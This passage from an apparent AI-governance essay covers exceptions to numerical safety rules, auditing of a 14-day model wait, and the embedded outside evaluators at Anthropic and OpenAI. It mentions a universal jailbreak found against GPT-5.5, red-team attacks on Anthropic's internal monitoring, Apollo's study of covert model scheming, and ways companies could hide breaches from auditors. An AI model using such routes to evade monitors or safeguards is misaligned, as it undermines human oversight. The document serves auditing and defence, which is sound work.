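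The middle arrangement, a presumption, seems the most useful for AI. If a hospital depends on a model that crosses a threshold, immediate withdrawal could do harm, so someone should be able to stop it by giving written reasons. If nobody does, the withdrawal should go ahead. Blocking a planned release is simpler, and a mistaken automatic block does little damage.

Deadlines should start from an event that the developer cannot postpone. A bank's 90-day deadline starts on the day it becomes critically undercapitalized, whereas Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analyzing a risky internal model starts from the company's own determination. A drafter could instead start the deadline at the end of the test run, and treat the threshold as crossed if there is no result within a fixed number of days.

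The bank statute has an especially good rule for waivers: they need a second signature from the FDIC. The FDIC has a reason to refuse because its fund has to pay if a doomed bank stays open and its losses grow. AI has no such body. An evaluator that would lose its reputation if a model deployed under a waiver caused harm is a weaker substitute, and an insurer that would have to pay for the harm might be a better one.

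A waiver can leave a dangerous fault uninspected for longer, as happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In autumn 2001, NRC staff were worried about cracks around the openings in the reactor lid and drafted an order to shut the plant down for inspection by 31 December. The operator objected, and the NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002. Acid had already done much of its damage to the lid by then. The lining held, so the delay caused no accident, but congressional auditors later found that the NRC had lacked suitable guidance for the decision and had not fully documented its reasons.

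Finally, the rule has to specify what ends the response. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run has no such condition. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, so there is no specific fault to fix before it can end.

Bank law is stricter about when obligations end. When an undercapitalized bank submits a plan to restore its capital, its parent company must guarantee that the bank will comply, with liability of up to 5% of the bank's assets. The guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalized on average in each of four consecutive quarters.

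A developer can adapt this for a capability test. In the earlier example, a model is held back if it passes more than 40 of 100 dangerous tasks. A model with a true pass rate of 45% has an 18% chance of passing 40 or fewer by luck. If the rule required two such scores in a row on fresh tasks, that chance would fall to about 3%. A model with a true pass rate of 30% would still stay within the limit on both tests about 97% of the time. The second test would take a few weeks and would seldom delay a safe model for longer than that.

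### Emergencies and exempt work

Suppose a developer is holding back a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and criminals begin to shut down hospital networks through a flaw that nobody can locate. Almost everyone would want the developer to use the model. If its rule had no exception for such an emergency, the developer would probably break the rule within a day, and it would have learned that it can ignore the rule when it has a good enough reason.

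The provision can copy the conditions for keeping a critically undercapitalized bank open: written reasons, a second body's agreement, an expiry date and a limit on renewals. It should also permit one named use rather than a general release. In this case, the developer's own staff could run the model on the hospitals' software without giving customers access to the model.

Exceptions should expire because the developers with the most users will have the best excuses. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. An AI company whose model runs in thousands of businesses can always point to someone a restriction would hurt. If the emergency lasts for months, the developer should have to change the rule openly.

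Exempt work, such as the safety research that Anthropic's 14-day wait allows, is harder to police than emergencies because it goes on all the time. An evaluator could approve a list of safety jobs before training ends, when nobody yet knows which of them will turn out to be useful for capabilities. Similarly, an undercapitalized bank may generally open a new line of business only if its supervisor has accepted its plan to restore capital and agrees that the new business will further that plan.

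The rule can also restrict where the results go. During the wait, a team could use the new model to search for faulty training data, but nobody could train another model on the corrected data until the wait was over. An auditor would then only need to check whether the new model's output had entered another training run, without having to guess the team's intent. This quarantine would delay useful safety improvements by up to 14 days, and urgent security fixes would need to bypass it. Researchers could still learn something from an exempt experiment and use the idea elsewhere, so the rule should also cap the computing power that exempt jobs may use.

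### When a rival goes first

The third common exception concerns competitors. In its summary of the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI writes that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to announce the change, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

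Those are real restrictions, and a clause like this may help a company keep the rest of its rule, because it has already written down what it will do when a competitor behaves badly. But that isn't guaranteed. Anthropic dropped its central pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, even though earlier versions had such clauses. The 2023 version allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. Under later versions, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones.

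OpenAI's clause can also permit large cuts to its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 50%. OpenAI could cut its own figure to 51% and still be more protective than the rival, so the decision would depend mostly on whether the overall risk would rise.

Consider someone who tries each model once and gets help unless both refuse. If the refusals are independent, the chance of getting help before OpenAI relaxes its safeguards is

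1 − 0.5 × 0.99 = 50.5%

and afterwards it is

1 − 0.5 × 0.51 = 74.5%

This is a large increase, so OpenAI should not use the clause. But if the same person can keep asking the rival's model until it answers, they will almost certainly get help anyway, and OpenAI's safeguards hardly matter. The same two percentages lead to opposite conclusions depending on how the rival limits repeated attempts, which OpenAI may not know.

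Under the framework, OpenAI decides which situation applies. An internal group of safety staff advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision. They would do this just as a rival had taken the lead and was winning customers. They would also need to judge whether the rival's model was comparable, using thresholds that OpenAI defined in words.

The argument also does not apply equally to every danger. A rival's careless release can make OpenAI's safeguards against misuse less valuable, because a criminal can use the rival's model instead. But that release doesn't make losing control of OpenAI's own model any safer. If two companies each have a model that might attack other people's computers, the second model adds to the damage the first could do. A clause about rivals should therefore cover only harms where the same person could get the same help from the rival's model.

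A stricter version would require an outside evaluator to test both models with the same method, confirm that the rival's is at least as capable, and estimate the risk before and after the change. The relaxation would end after 90 days unless the evaluator confirmed it again, and sooner if the rival withdrew its model or fixed it. Rivals might refuse to cooperate, but the evaluator could still buy access to any model on public sale and test it. If the rival's model is not on sale to outsiders, there is less reason to match its safeguards.

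When a rule's response is short, such as a 14-day wait, the drafter can keep the exceptions simpler by leaving competitors out entirely. Little that a competitor does in that time could justify ending the wait early, and the developer would have time to amend the rule in response to a lasting change in the competition.

### Changing the rule

Each of the twelve frameworks compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how the company will update it. Describing the update process does not limit it, and a company is hardly bound by a threshold that it can rewrite after an internal review.

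U.S. bank law makes parts of its capital rules easier to tighten than to loosen. Under the U.S. Code, a supervisor can add a new capital measure on its own, but it needs the agreement of the other federal banking agencies to drop a measure that Congress required. Supervisors set most of the ratios, but Congress did not allow them to set the critical level below 2% of assets. Since GAO's 2011 report, supervisors have raised one of the ratios for a well-capitalized bank from 6% to 8% and added another measure.

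An AI developer could adopt the same asymmetry by making stricter terms effective at once and looser ones only after a notice period. The notice period gives critics time to object and prevents the developer from loosening the threshold on the day it gets a bad result. But a developer that can predict the result can give notice early. If the odds of success double every four months, as in the earlier example, a model line with a pass rate of 41% will reach a threshold of 50% in about two months. A developer that gives 60 days' notice when its models are at 35% will therefore have the looser threshold in force before they reach 50%.

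A drafter can prevent this by banning any loosening of the threshold once the developer is close to it. If "close" means within six months at that growth rate, the ban starts at a pass rate of 26%, the six-month limit from the earlier formula. Below 26%, the developer may propose a higher threshold with the usual notice, but above it the old threshold stays in force for the current generation of models.

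People learn most about a threshold when they approach it. The Federal Reserve's good reasons to look beyond 6.5% unemployment became clear only as unemployment fell, and Anthropic may also have had good reasons to rewrite its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. An absolute bar on changes would force a developer to follow a number even after everyone agreed it was wrong. It would be better to let an outside body approve exceptions, and to require the developer to publish the result under the old wording too, so that readers could see whether the change had altered the decision.

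A developer can also loosen a rule without editing it, by changing the test. Suppose it replaces version 1 of a test with a harder version 2, and a model that passed 50% of the old tasks passes 30% of the new ones. If the threshold stays at 50%, the developer can now release a much more capable model. The developer should keep a frozen copy of the version that the rule names, including the tasks, instructions and scoring code. To move to a new version, it can run both versions on the same set of models and find the new score that matches the old threshold. Until then, a model should have to stay below the threshold on both versions.

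A frozen test gradually gets easier for models whose training data includes its leaked tasks. In a rule that restricts dangerous capabilities, this would cause false alarms more often than missed cases, so freezing the test seems tolerable for a year or so.

Outsiders also need a log of what changed. The regulation that sets bank ratios is a good model. It dates from July 1998, and eCFR lists eight later amendments at the end of the text, each with a date and a page number in the government's official journal, so anyone can look up the earlier text and see what the ratio was on a given day.

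Anthropic keeps a record of this kind for the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One entry gives the date it met its goal on testing safeguards, which was almost three months early. Such a record is most valuable for goals the company missed or dropped, since it would be tempted to delete those. Each entry should keep the original wording and deadline next to the outcome, because otherwise a company can meet a goal by quietly changing it. A record of goals is easier to keep honestly than a log of thresholds, because missing a goal is embarrassing but crossing a threshold can stop a release.

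A log of a numerical response rule should also record every waiver and exemption. Without this record, a rule could look strict to readers even if its owner had granted an exception for each of the last five models.

### The 14-day wait as a full rule

Anthropic has announced the 14 days, the restriction on research use and the exemption for safety work. The illustrative rule below adds the missing parts. Every number in it except the 14 days is invented.

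> 1. This rule covers every newly trained version of a model, unless an outside evaluator using version 1 of test T finds with 95% confidence that the version scores less than 3 points above the last model that served a wait.
> 2. The wait lasts 14 days from the time Anthropic registers the finished version with the evaluator. Hours missing from the job logs do not count toward the 14 days.
> 3. Until the wait ends, no computing job that contributes to another model's data, design or training may call this version or an earlier one from the same training run.
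> 4. Security, safety and alignment jobs are exempt if the evaluator approved them before training ended. Together they may use at most 5% of Anthropic's computing power. Their output may not be used in other models until the wait ends, except for urgent security fixes.
> 5. To stop serious harm already under way, Anthropic may allow one named use for up to seven days if the evaluator agrees in writing. It may renew this once, and must publish its reasons within two days.
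> 6. A rival's conduct does not shorten a wait.
> 7. Each barred job adds 14 days to the wait, and Anthropic must delete the job's output.
> 8. The evaluator publishes its finding within seven days of the end of the wait.
> 9. Anthropic may tighten this rule at once. It may loosen the rule only with 90 days' public notice and the evaluator's consent, and the looser rule never applies to a model already in training.
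> 10. Anthropic keeps a permanent public log of every wait, exemption, emergency use and barred job, and of every change to the rule or the test.

The first line compares each version with the last model that went through a wait, so a series of small improvements that adds up to 3 points triggers a new wait. The line also applies to each version until the evaluator clears it. If testing takes 20 days, the wait runs in full, so Anthropic gains nothing by giving the evaluator too little time.

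Suppose Anthropic registers a model on 1 March, so the wait should end on 15 March, and a research team uses the model on 2 March to write training code. Under the seventh line, the wait now lasts until 29 March. If a breach only restarted the 14-day wait, the wait would end on 16 March. A breach at the start would then add only one day and one near the end almost two weeks, even though the early breach gives the team a longer head start.

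## Auditing whether the rule was followed

In the example above, a research team used Anthropic's new model on 2 March, one day into a 14-day wait. The extra 14 days are added only if someone finds out. Anthropic might discover the breach and report it, but anyone who does not want to rely on that needs an audit, an examination by someone independent of the people who made the decisions.

### Three audits

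An auditor can ask whether the measurement was sound, whether the company carried out the response, and whether the rule is adequate. Each question requires different evidence and often different people to answer it.

| Audit | Evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Was the measurement sound? | Test instructions, scoring code, full transcripts, number of attempts, time and tokens spent | The exact model tested, with the tools to run it |
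| Did the company carry out the response? | Job logs, permission records, release dates, approvals of exceptions | Internal systems and private conversations with staff |
| Is the rule adequate? | Threat models, past incidents, results for models near the threshold | Safety research, unreleased models and the people who use them |

Auditing a measurement takes evaluators who are good at elicitation, but auditing a response is more like accounting. To audit the 14-day wait, the auditor needs to know who ran the model, when and for what, but little about how it works.

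Whether a rule is adequate is a matter of judgment, and competent auditors may disagree. Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio was well within the top category shortly before the bank collapsed, so an audit of the ratio would have found nothing wrong. An AI company could also pass the first two audits with a rule that protects nobody. The auditor should publish the opinion on adequacy separately, because otherwise people will hear that a company passed its audit and conclude that its models are safe.

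Mowshowitz worries that a determined company could easily game even an audited risk report. Numerical rules help a little, because whether a barred job ran during the 14 days is a question of fact, even if it is hard to establish.

### When the rule applies and when someone checks it

In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) distinguish the stage a rule covers from the stage at which somebody checks compliance. Their main example is a lender that trains an algorithm to approve loans. A regulator could restrict the training data in advance, set conditions that the finished algorithm must meet before the lender uses it, or penalize the lender afterwards for bad results.

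Restrictions set in advance are rigid because the regulator writes them without seeing the algorithm. Penalties for results may punish a lender for bad luck, because defaults also depend on who applies for loans and how the economy does. Gillis and colleagues see the most promise in rules about the finished algorithm. Such rules are hardly possible for human loan officers, since nobody can write down beforehand everything an officer will decide.

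The regulator can still choose when to check. It could inspect every algorithm before use, which may prevent harm but costs more. Or it could wait until something goes wrong and then ask whether the algorithm was acceptable given what the lender knew at the time.

Rules for releasing AI models mostly concern the finished model too, and when to check depends on how bad a late discovery would be. If a model might help someone build a weapon, the auditor should confirm the test result before release. For the 14-day wait, a later check seems tolerable. If the auditor discovers a breach on day 20, the company has gained a head start but can still delete what the barred job produced.

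A late check is possible only if the developer has kept the evidence. To repeat a capability test six months later, an auditor needs both the frozen test and the model that was tested. A developer that has since trained the model further may no longer have the tested version. The rule should therefore say what the developer has to keep and for how long.

Gillis and colleagues also point out that some rules are much easier to check than others. Comparing an algorithm with a fixed list of permitted ones takes less work than deciding whether it was acceptable given its training data. Auditing the wait requires both kinds of check. Looking up whether a job was on a list that the evaluator approved before training ended takes seconds, but deciding whether the job really was safety work requires an expert.

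### The text and the starting date

The auditor starts by establishing exactly what the rule said, preferably from a copy dated before the event. A company may have rules in more than one document. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Rules can also come from other kinds of text, such as the essay that set out the 14-day wait. Before opening any logs, the auditor should get a written answer on which text governs and what its unclear words mean, because afterwards both sides will know which reading produces a breach.

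An auditor needs to know which version of the model was tested, as well as which version of the rule applied. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at Britain's AI Security Institute, testing the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's refusals across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this for the final version. But the institute could not properly test that version, so its finding applied to a configuration that OpenAI was no longer going to release.

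To check the wait, the auditor has to establish when training ended. Under the illustrative rule, the 14 days start when Anthropic registers the finished version with the evaluator. Anthropic could register a version too early and continue training it during the wait. To prevent this, Anthropic could give the evaluator a hash of the model file, a short code that anyone can compute from the file and that changes if any part of the file changes. After the wait, the auditor computes the hash of the model that researchers are using. If the two hashes differ, the model has been altered since registration and is a new version, which needs either its own wait or a finding that it falls under the 3-point margin.

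The company gains nothing by registering the model late, because the illustrative rule bars research use of the model until the wait ends, including before registration. The auditor can look for such use by comparing the time of the last training step in the training log with the time of the first job that called the model.

### Records that a company cannot quietly change

Next the auditor needs the records, in a form that would reveal any later editing. One common method is to chain the log entries together. If H is the function that computes a hash, the code for entry *i* is

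hᵢ = H(entry *i*, hᵢ₋₁)

Each code depends on the one before it. Suppose Anthropic sends the evaluator the latest code every evening. If, a week later, somebody deletes the log entry for the barred job of 2 March, every code from that entry onwards changes and no longer matches the one the evaluator has on file. The codes also reveal no trade secrets, because in practice nobody can work out the log from a well-made code.

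The chain protects the log only against later changes. It does not reveal whether an employee described a job falsely when it started, or whether a job was never logged.

The auditor can look for missing jobs by comparing the log with the hardware. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in 14 days. Suppose the recorded jobs and idle time add up to 33.3 million. The gap is less than 1%, but it equals almost 900 chips running throughout the wait, which is enough for substantial research. Electricity meter readings and cloud providers' bills would help because they come from other companies. The auditor should also ask for a record of every time somebody copied or loaded the model file, because jobs run with a copy on another cluster would not show up in the first cluster's totals.

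Auditors can also use statements that a company made for another purpose. The blog Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" to pretraining. It accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus can get a company into legal trouble.

### Repeating the tests and looking for what is missing

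If the rule depends on a test score, the auditor repeats all or part of the test. Suppose a developer reports that its model passed 38 of 100 dangerous tasks, just under a limit of 40. The auditor draws 100 fresh tasks of the same kind, and the model passes 52. With the same model and equally good elicitation, chance would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. The gap is a good reason to compare the two setups and see whether the developer gave the model less time or worse tools, though it does not prove that the developer cheated.

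The auditor also has to look for models and uses that the company left out. To find missing models, the auditor can start by comparing a list of every training run above a certain size with the list of registered models. Anthropic had several unreleased models in 2026, so a list based on its public products would have missed them.

Uses are harder to trace. If Anthropic is already selling the new model, an employee could open a customer account and use it for research. Anthropic's agreement with METR puts customer data off limits, so METR could not search those accounts itself. Anthropic could instead match its staff's names and payment details against the accounts while METR watches.

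Employees may know about uses that appear in no log. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. An auditor may learn more by asking researchers what they did during the wait than by reading more log entries.

### Sampling 300 safety jobs

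The auditor also has to check whether jobs labelled as exempt safety work were labelled correctly. Suppose staff labelled 20,000 jobs this way during the 14 days. That is too many to examine individually, so the auditor checks a random sample of 300 and finds that every label is correct.

If a share p of all the labels were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

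p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

When the auditor finds no errors, the bound is about 3 divided by the sample size, so it would be about 0.1% for 3,000 jobs. If the auditor found one wrong label among the 300, the bound would be about 1.6%.

One percent of 20,000 is 200 jobs, so the result is compatible with a fair amount of barred research. If only 20 jobs were mislabelled, the auditor would have a 74% chance of missing all of them.

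Counting jobs gives a five-minute script the same weight as an experiment that occupies a thousand chips for a week. The auditor can correct for this by sampling chip-hours at random instead of jobs, then examining the job each hour belongs to. Financial auditors similarly sample dollars rather than invoices. If none of 300 sampled chip-hours belongs to a mislabelled job, at most about 1% of the exempt computing power went to mislabelled work. A job that used a tenth of the exempt computing power would almost certainly appear in the sample.

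Reviewers make mistakes too. To estimate how often, the auditor could add 20 jobs that a second team knows to be mislabelled, without telling the reviewers which they are. If the reviewers catch 16, they seem to notice about 80% of wrong labels, and the bound rises from 1% to about 1.2%. Jobs on which experts disagree, such as cleaning up training data, are harder to check. If two reviewers disagreed about 15 of the 300 jobs, the auditor should give the bound with and without those jobs counted as mislabelled. Counting all 15 raises it to about 7.6%.

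These figures cover only jobs on the list from which the auditor drew the sample. The sample could not include a job that nobody logged, or a barred job that somebody labelled as customer support. The statistics are therefore the easy part of this audit, and most of the effort should go into making sure the list is complete.

The last step is to write a report, which should give the text of the rule, the period, the sample, the errors and everything the auditor asked for and did not get. The report should allow for three verdicts: the company kept the rule, the company broke it, or the auditor could not tell. Without the third, "we found no breach" can mean either that the company kept the rule or that the auditor could not tell.

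### How much assurance an audit provides

Audits that reach the same verdict can deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. Level 1, the lowest, covers audits of particular systems over a limited period. The highest level calls for continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The upper levels need technology and institutions that do not yet exist.

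Someone drafting a rule can specify a level on the scale instead of just promising "an independent audit". An audit of the wait that relies on Anthropic's own job log would provide only modest assurance, because the auditor would have to assume that the log is complete. Checking the log against electricity use and the movement of model files would provide more assurance. These checks seem an unnecessary expense for a 14-day experiment, but a treaty between governments that distrust each other would be worth little without them.

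### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models for a few days before release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each let some outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Other evaluators start with less access, under a three-tier system that Anthropic is developing. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

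METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast came from a separate project, which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says began well before the embedded evaluators. The estimate still gives an idea of what this kind of access can produce, as does an exercise METR lists on its website, in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

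OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes most of the terms. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds some of the limits on Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers.

| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Right to publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but may require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | METR takes no fee |
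| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with agreed models, periods and questions, and employees whom OpenAI approves | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence | Not reported |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | May publish its findings | METR takes no fee |
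| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, tests, results and staff | May not publish results about internal-only models | Not reported |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Signals from training runs, alongside OpenAI's researchers | Reports mainly to OpenAI, and will publish some findings | Not reported |

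METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but companies have provided it with access and tokens, according to its *Featured Research* page. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that donors fund the organization.

OpenAI's four agreements mostly cover whether its models misbehave and whether its tests and monitors would detect it. Mowshowitz observes that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In the terms used above, they are audits of measurements. OpenAI and Transluce plan to run a second project for about eight weeks in early 2027 to study how test results inform decisions to release a model, which is the closest OpenAI comes to an audit of the response. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover the company's practices, so METR could in principle audit the 14-day wait.

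### The White House Accord

Outside audits are also part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor would thus examine the companies' own controls, and directors would hear the results.

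The accord is voluntary. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. What an auditor may see and publish, and who pays, will depend on the contract each company signs. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls" there. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but objects that OpenAI cited the accord instead of the stronger promise its chief executive had made two weeks earlier.

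An audit of safety controls can also fail to check whether a numerical rule was followed. A company may have an excellent procedure for approving exceptions and still have approved too many. The auditor should be able to examine individual decisions as well as the procedure.

### Less access than promised

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised evaluators access like an employee's. Critics of OpenAI's program say it falls well short of this. Von Arx told NPR that nobody has access to the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the four organizations really seem able to talk to staff. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the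 relationships over time.

The argument became public in December. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of not giving the access it had agreed to, and of treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could request more. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and had contact with staff.

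Neither of them named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. They could if the two organizations had published a list of what Apollo would receive and by when. Nightingale argued in a memo that Apollo doesn't have enough access to establish what it has to, and expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would embarrass OpenAI, but it would be a proper result for an audit, whereas a favorable verdict based on too little evidence would be a failure.

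Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern about leaks. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings said that the same information can be both valuable to a competitor and important for judging a model's risks.

Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes information about a model's architecture, the design of its internal structure. An auditor of the 14-day wait doesn't need this information, because the log shows who used the model whatever its design. But someone checking whether people can still follow a model's reasoning may need it, since some designs would let models reason at length while writing less of it down.

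Redactions cause a different problem, because readers can't see evidence that the auditor has seen. Infobae notes that Anthropic's redactions to the report on research speed force the public to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. McCandlish accepts that "this makes it harder for others to check METR's work", but thinks Anthropic made the right decision.

Apollo's terms include a sensible partial remedy. OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A second evaluator could also read the full version and state publicly whether the evidence supports the verdict. One more person would then know the redacted information, which seems a small drawback.

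### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and denies firing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this. They say they never received a written explanation of what information they were accused of mishandling, and deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

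The case bears on audits because Korbak was talking to someone who was working on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on the investigation, and METR had hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help read the logs. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and also on Signal, a messaging app that OpenAI had not approved for this. When OpenAI looked for the source of a news story about its model designs, its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, according to Balesni. Greenblatt denies being the source. OpenAI says the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, and Wang's case involved an executive's email rather than Signal.

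Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, and OpenAI has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks, but the effect on an audit is the same whoever is right. Korbak says that colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. His claim deserves some caution because he is a party to the dispute, but such fear would be unsurprising. He wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, which would protect the companies too. The rules could name the approved channel, the excluded topics and the person who decides doubtful cases. They should also let employees talk to the auditor without their managers learning what they said. METR asked developers for private staff interviews the day before Anthropic announced their agreement.

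### Too few people

Auditors with full access still need enough people to read the material. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier AI laboratory. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell replies that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents an employee receives.

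This is convincing for a general review of a company's safety, but less so for a single rule. If examining a job takes 20 minutes and two people check each of the 300 jobs in the sample, the work takes 200 hours. Six people could do that in a working week, just within the seven days that the illustrative rule allows for publishing a finding. But they would have little time left for unlogged jobs, and a company that adopts several rules at once would therefore need a larger team.

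### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that displeases them may not be invited back. This applies even to METR, which takes no money but needs access to do its work. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent of the developer, for instance by owning no shares in it and receiving no funding from it.

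Goodfire has closer ties to the companies. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, relaying a report by The Information, says that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025. Goodfire's managers turned down a sale because they thought the company might be worth more if it stayed independent and sold technology to several AI developers. Their refusal suggests independence from OpenAI, but their reason for it shows that they hope to have AI developers as customers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which may be very useful but is not an audit.

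The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in India. In the state of Gujarat, plants that may pollute heavily had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to new rules for two years. For these plants:

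- the researchers assigned auditors at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool
- other technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent technicians who measured the same plants' emissions found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest people.

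The experiment changed several things together, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed. An evaluator can rerun a test on a stored AI model, just as a technician can measure a chimney's smoke again the next day, but nobody can repeat a judgment about whether a rule is adequate and expect the same answer. The old system in Gujarat was also an established market in which plants could shop for a lenient auditor. METR and Apollo have reputations to lose and have criticized the companies they work with, so it would be unfair to assume that they skew their results as much as the Gujarat auditors did.

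Still, AI developers could copy much of the design. They could pay into a common fund, and a body they do not control could assign the evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes an appendix on the risks of having the audited company pay and on the alternatives. Random assignment would be difficult now because so few organizations are qualified, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

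Repeating some of the auditor's work would be much easier. After the first evaluator had submitted its findings, a second could choose 30 of the 300 safety jobs and re-examine them. If the first had wrongly approved a tenth of the 300, the second would have about a 96% chance of drawing at least one of those jobs. At 20 minutes a job, this would take ten hours.

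## Enforcing the rule

An auditor can report that a company broke its rule, but somebody else has to penalize the company. State attorneys general, regulators, investors, customers and the company's own board can all do so in principle. They need different evidence, work at different speeds, and can impose penalties of very different severity.

### Laws that enforce the developer's own text

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework and to comply with it. The developer chooses the thresholds in its framework, and they need not be numbers. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue have lighter duties, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

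The law also bans developers from making "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk, and bans large developers from making them about their frameworks (DLA Piper, 2025). The second ban covers what a company says about its own compliance (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Neither ban applies to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

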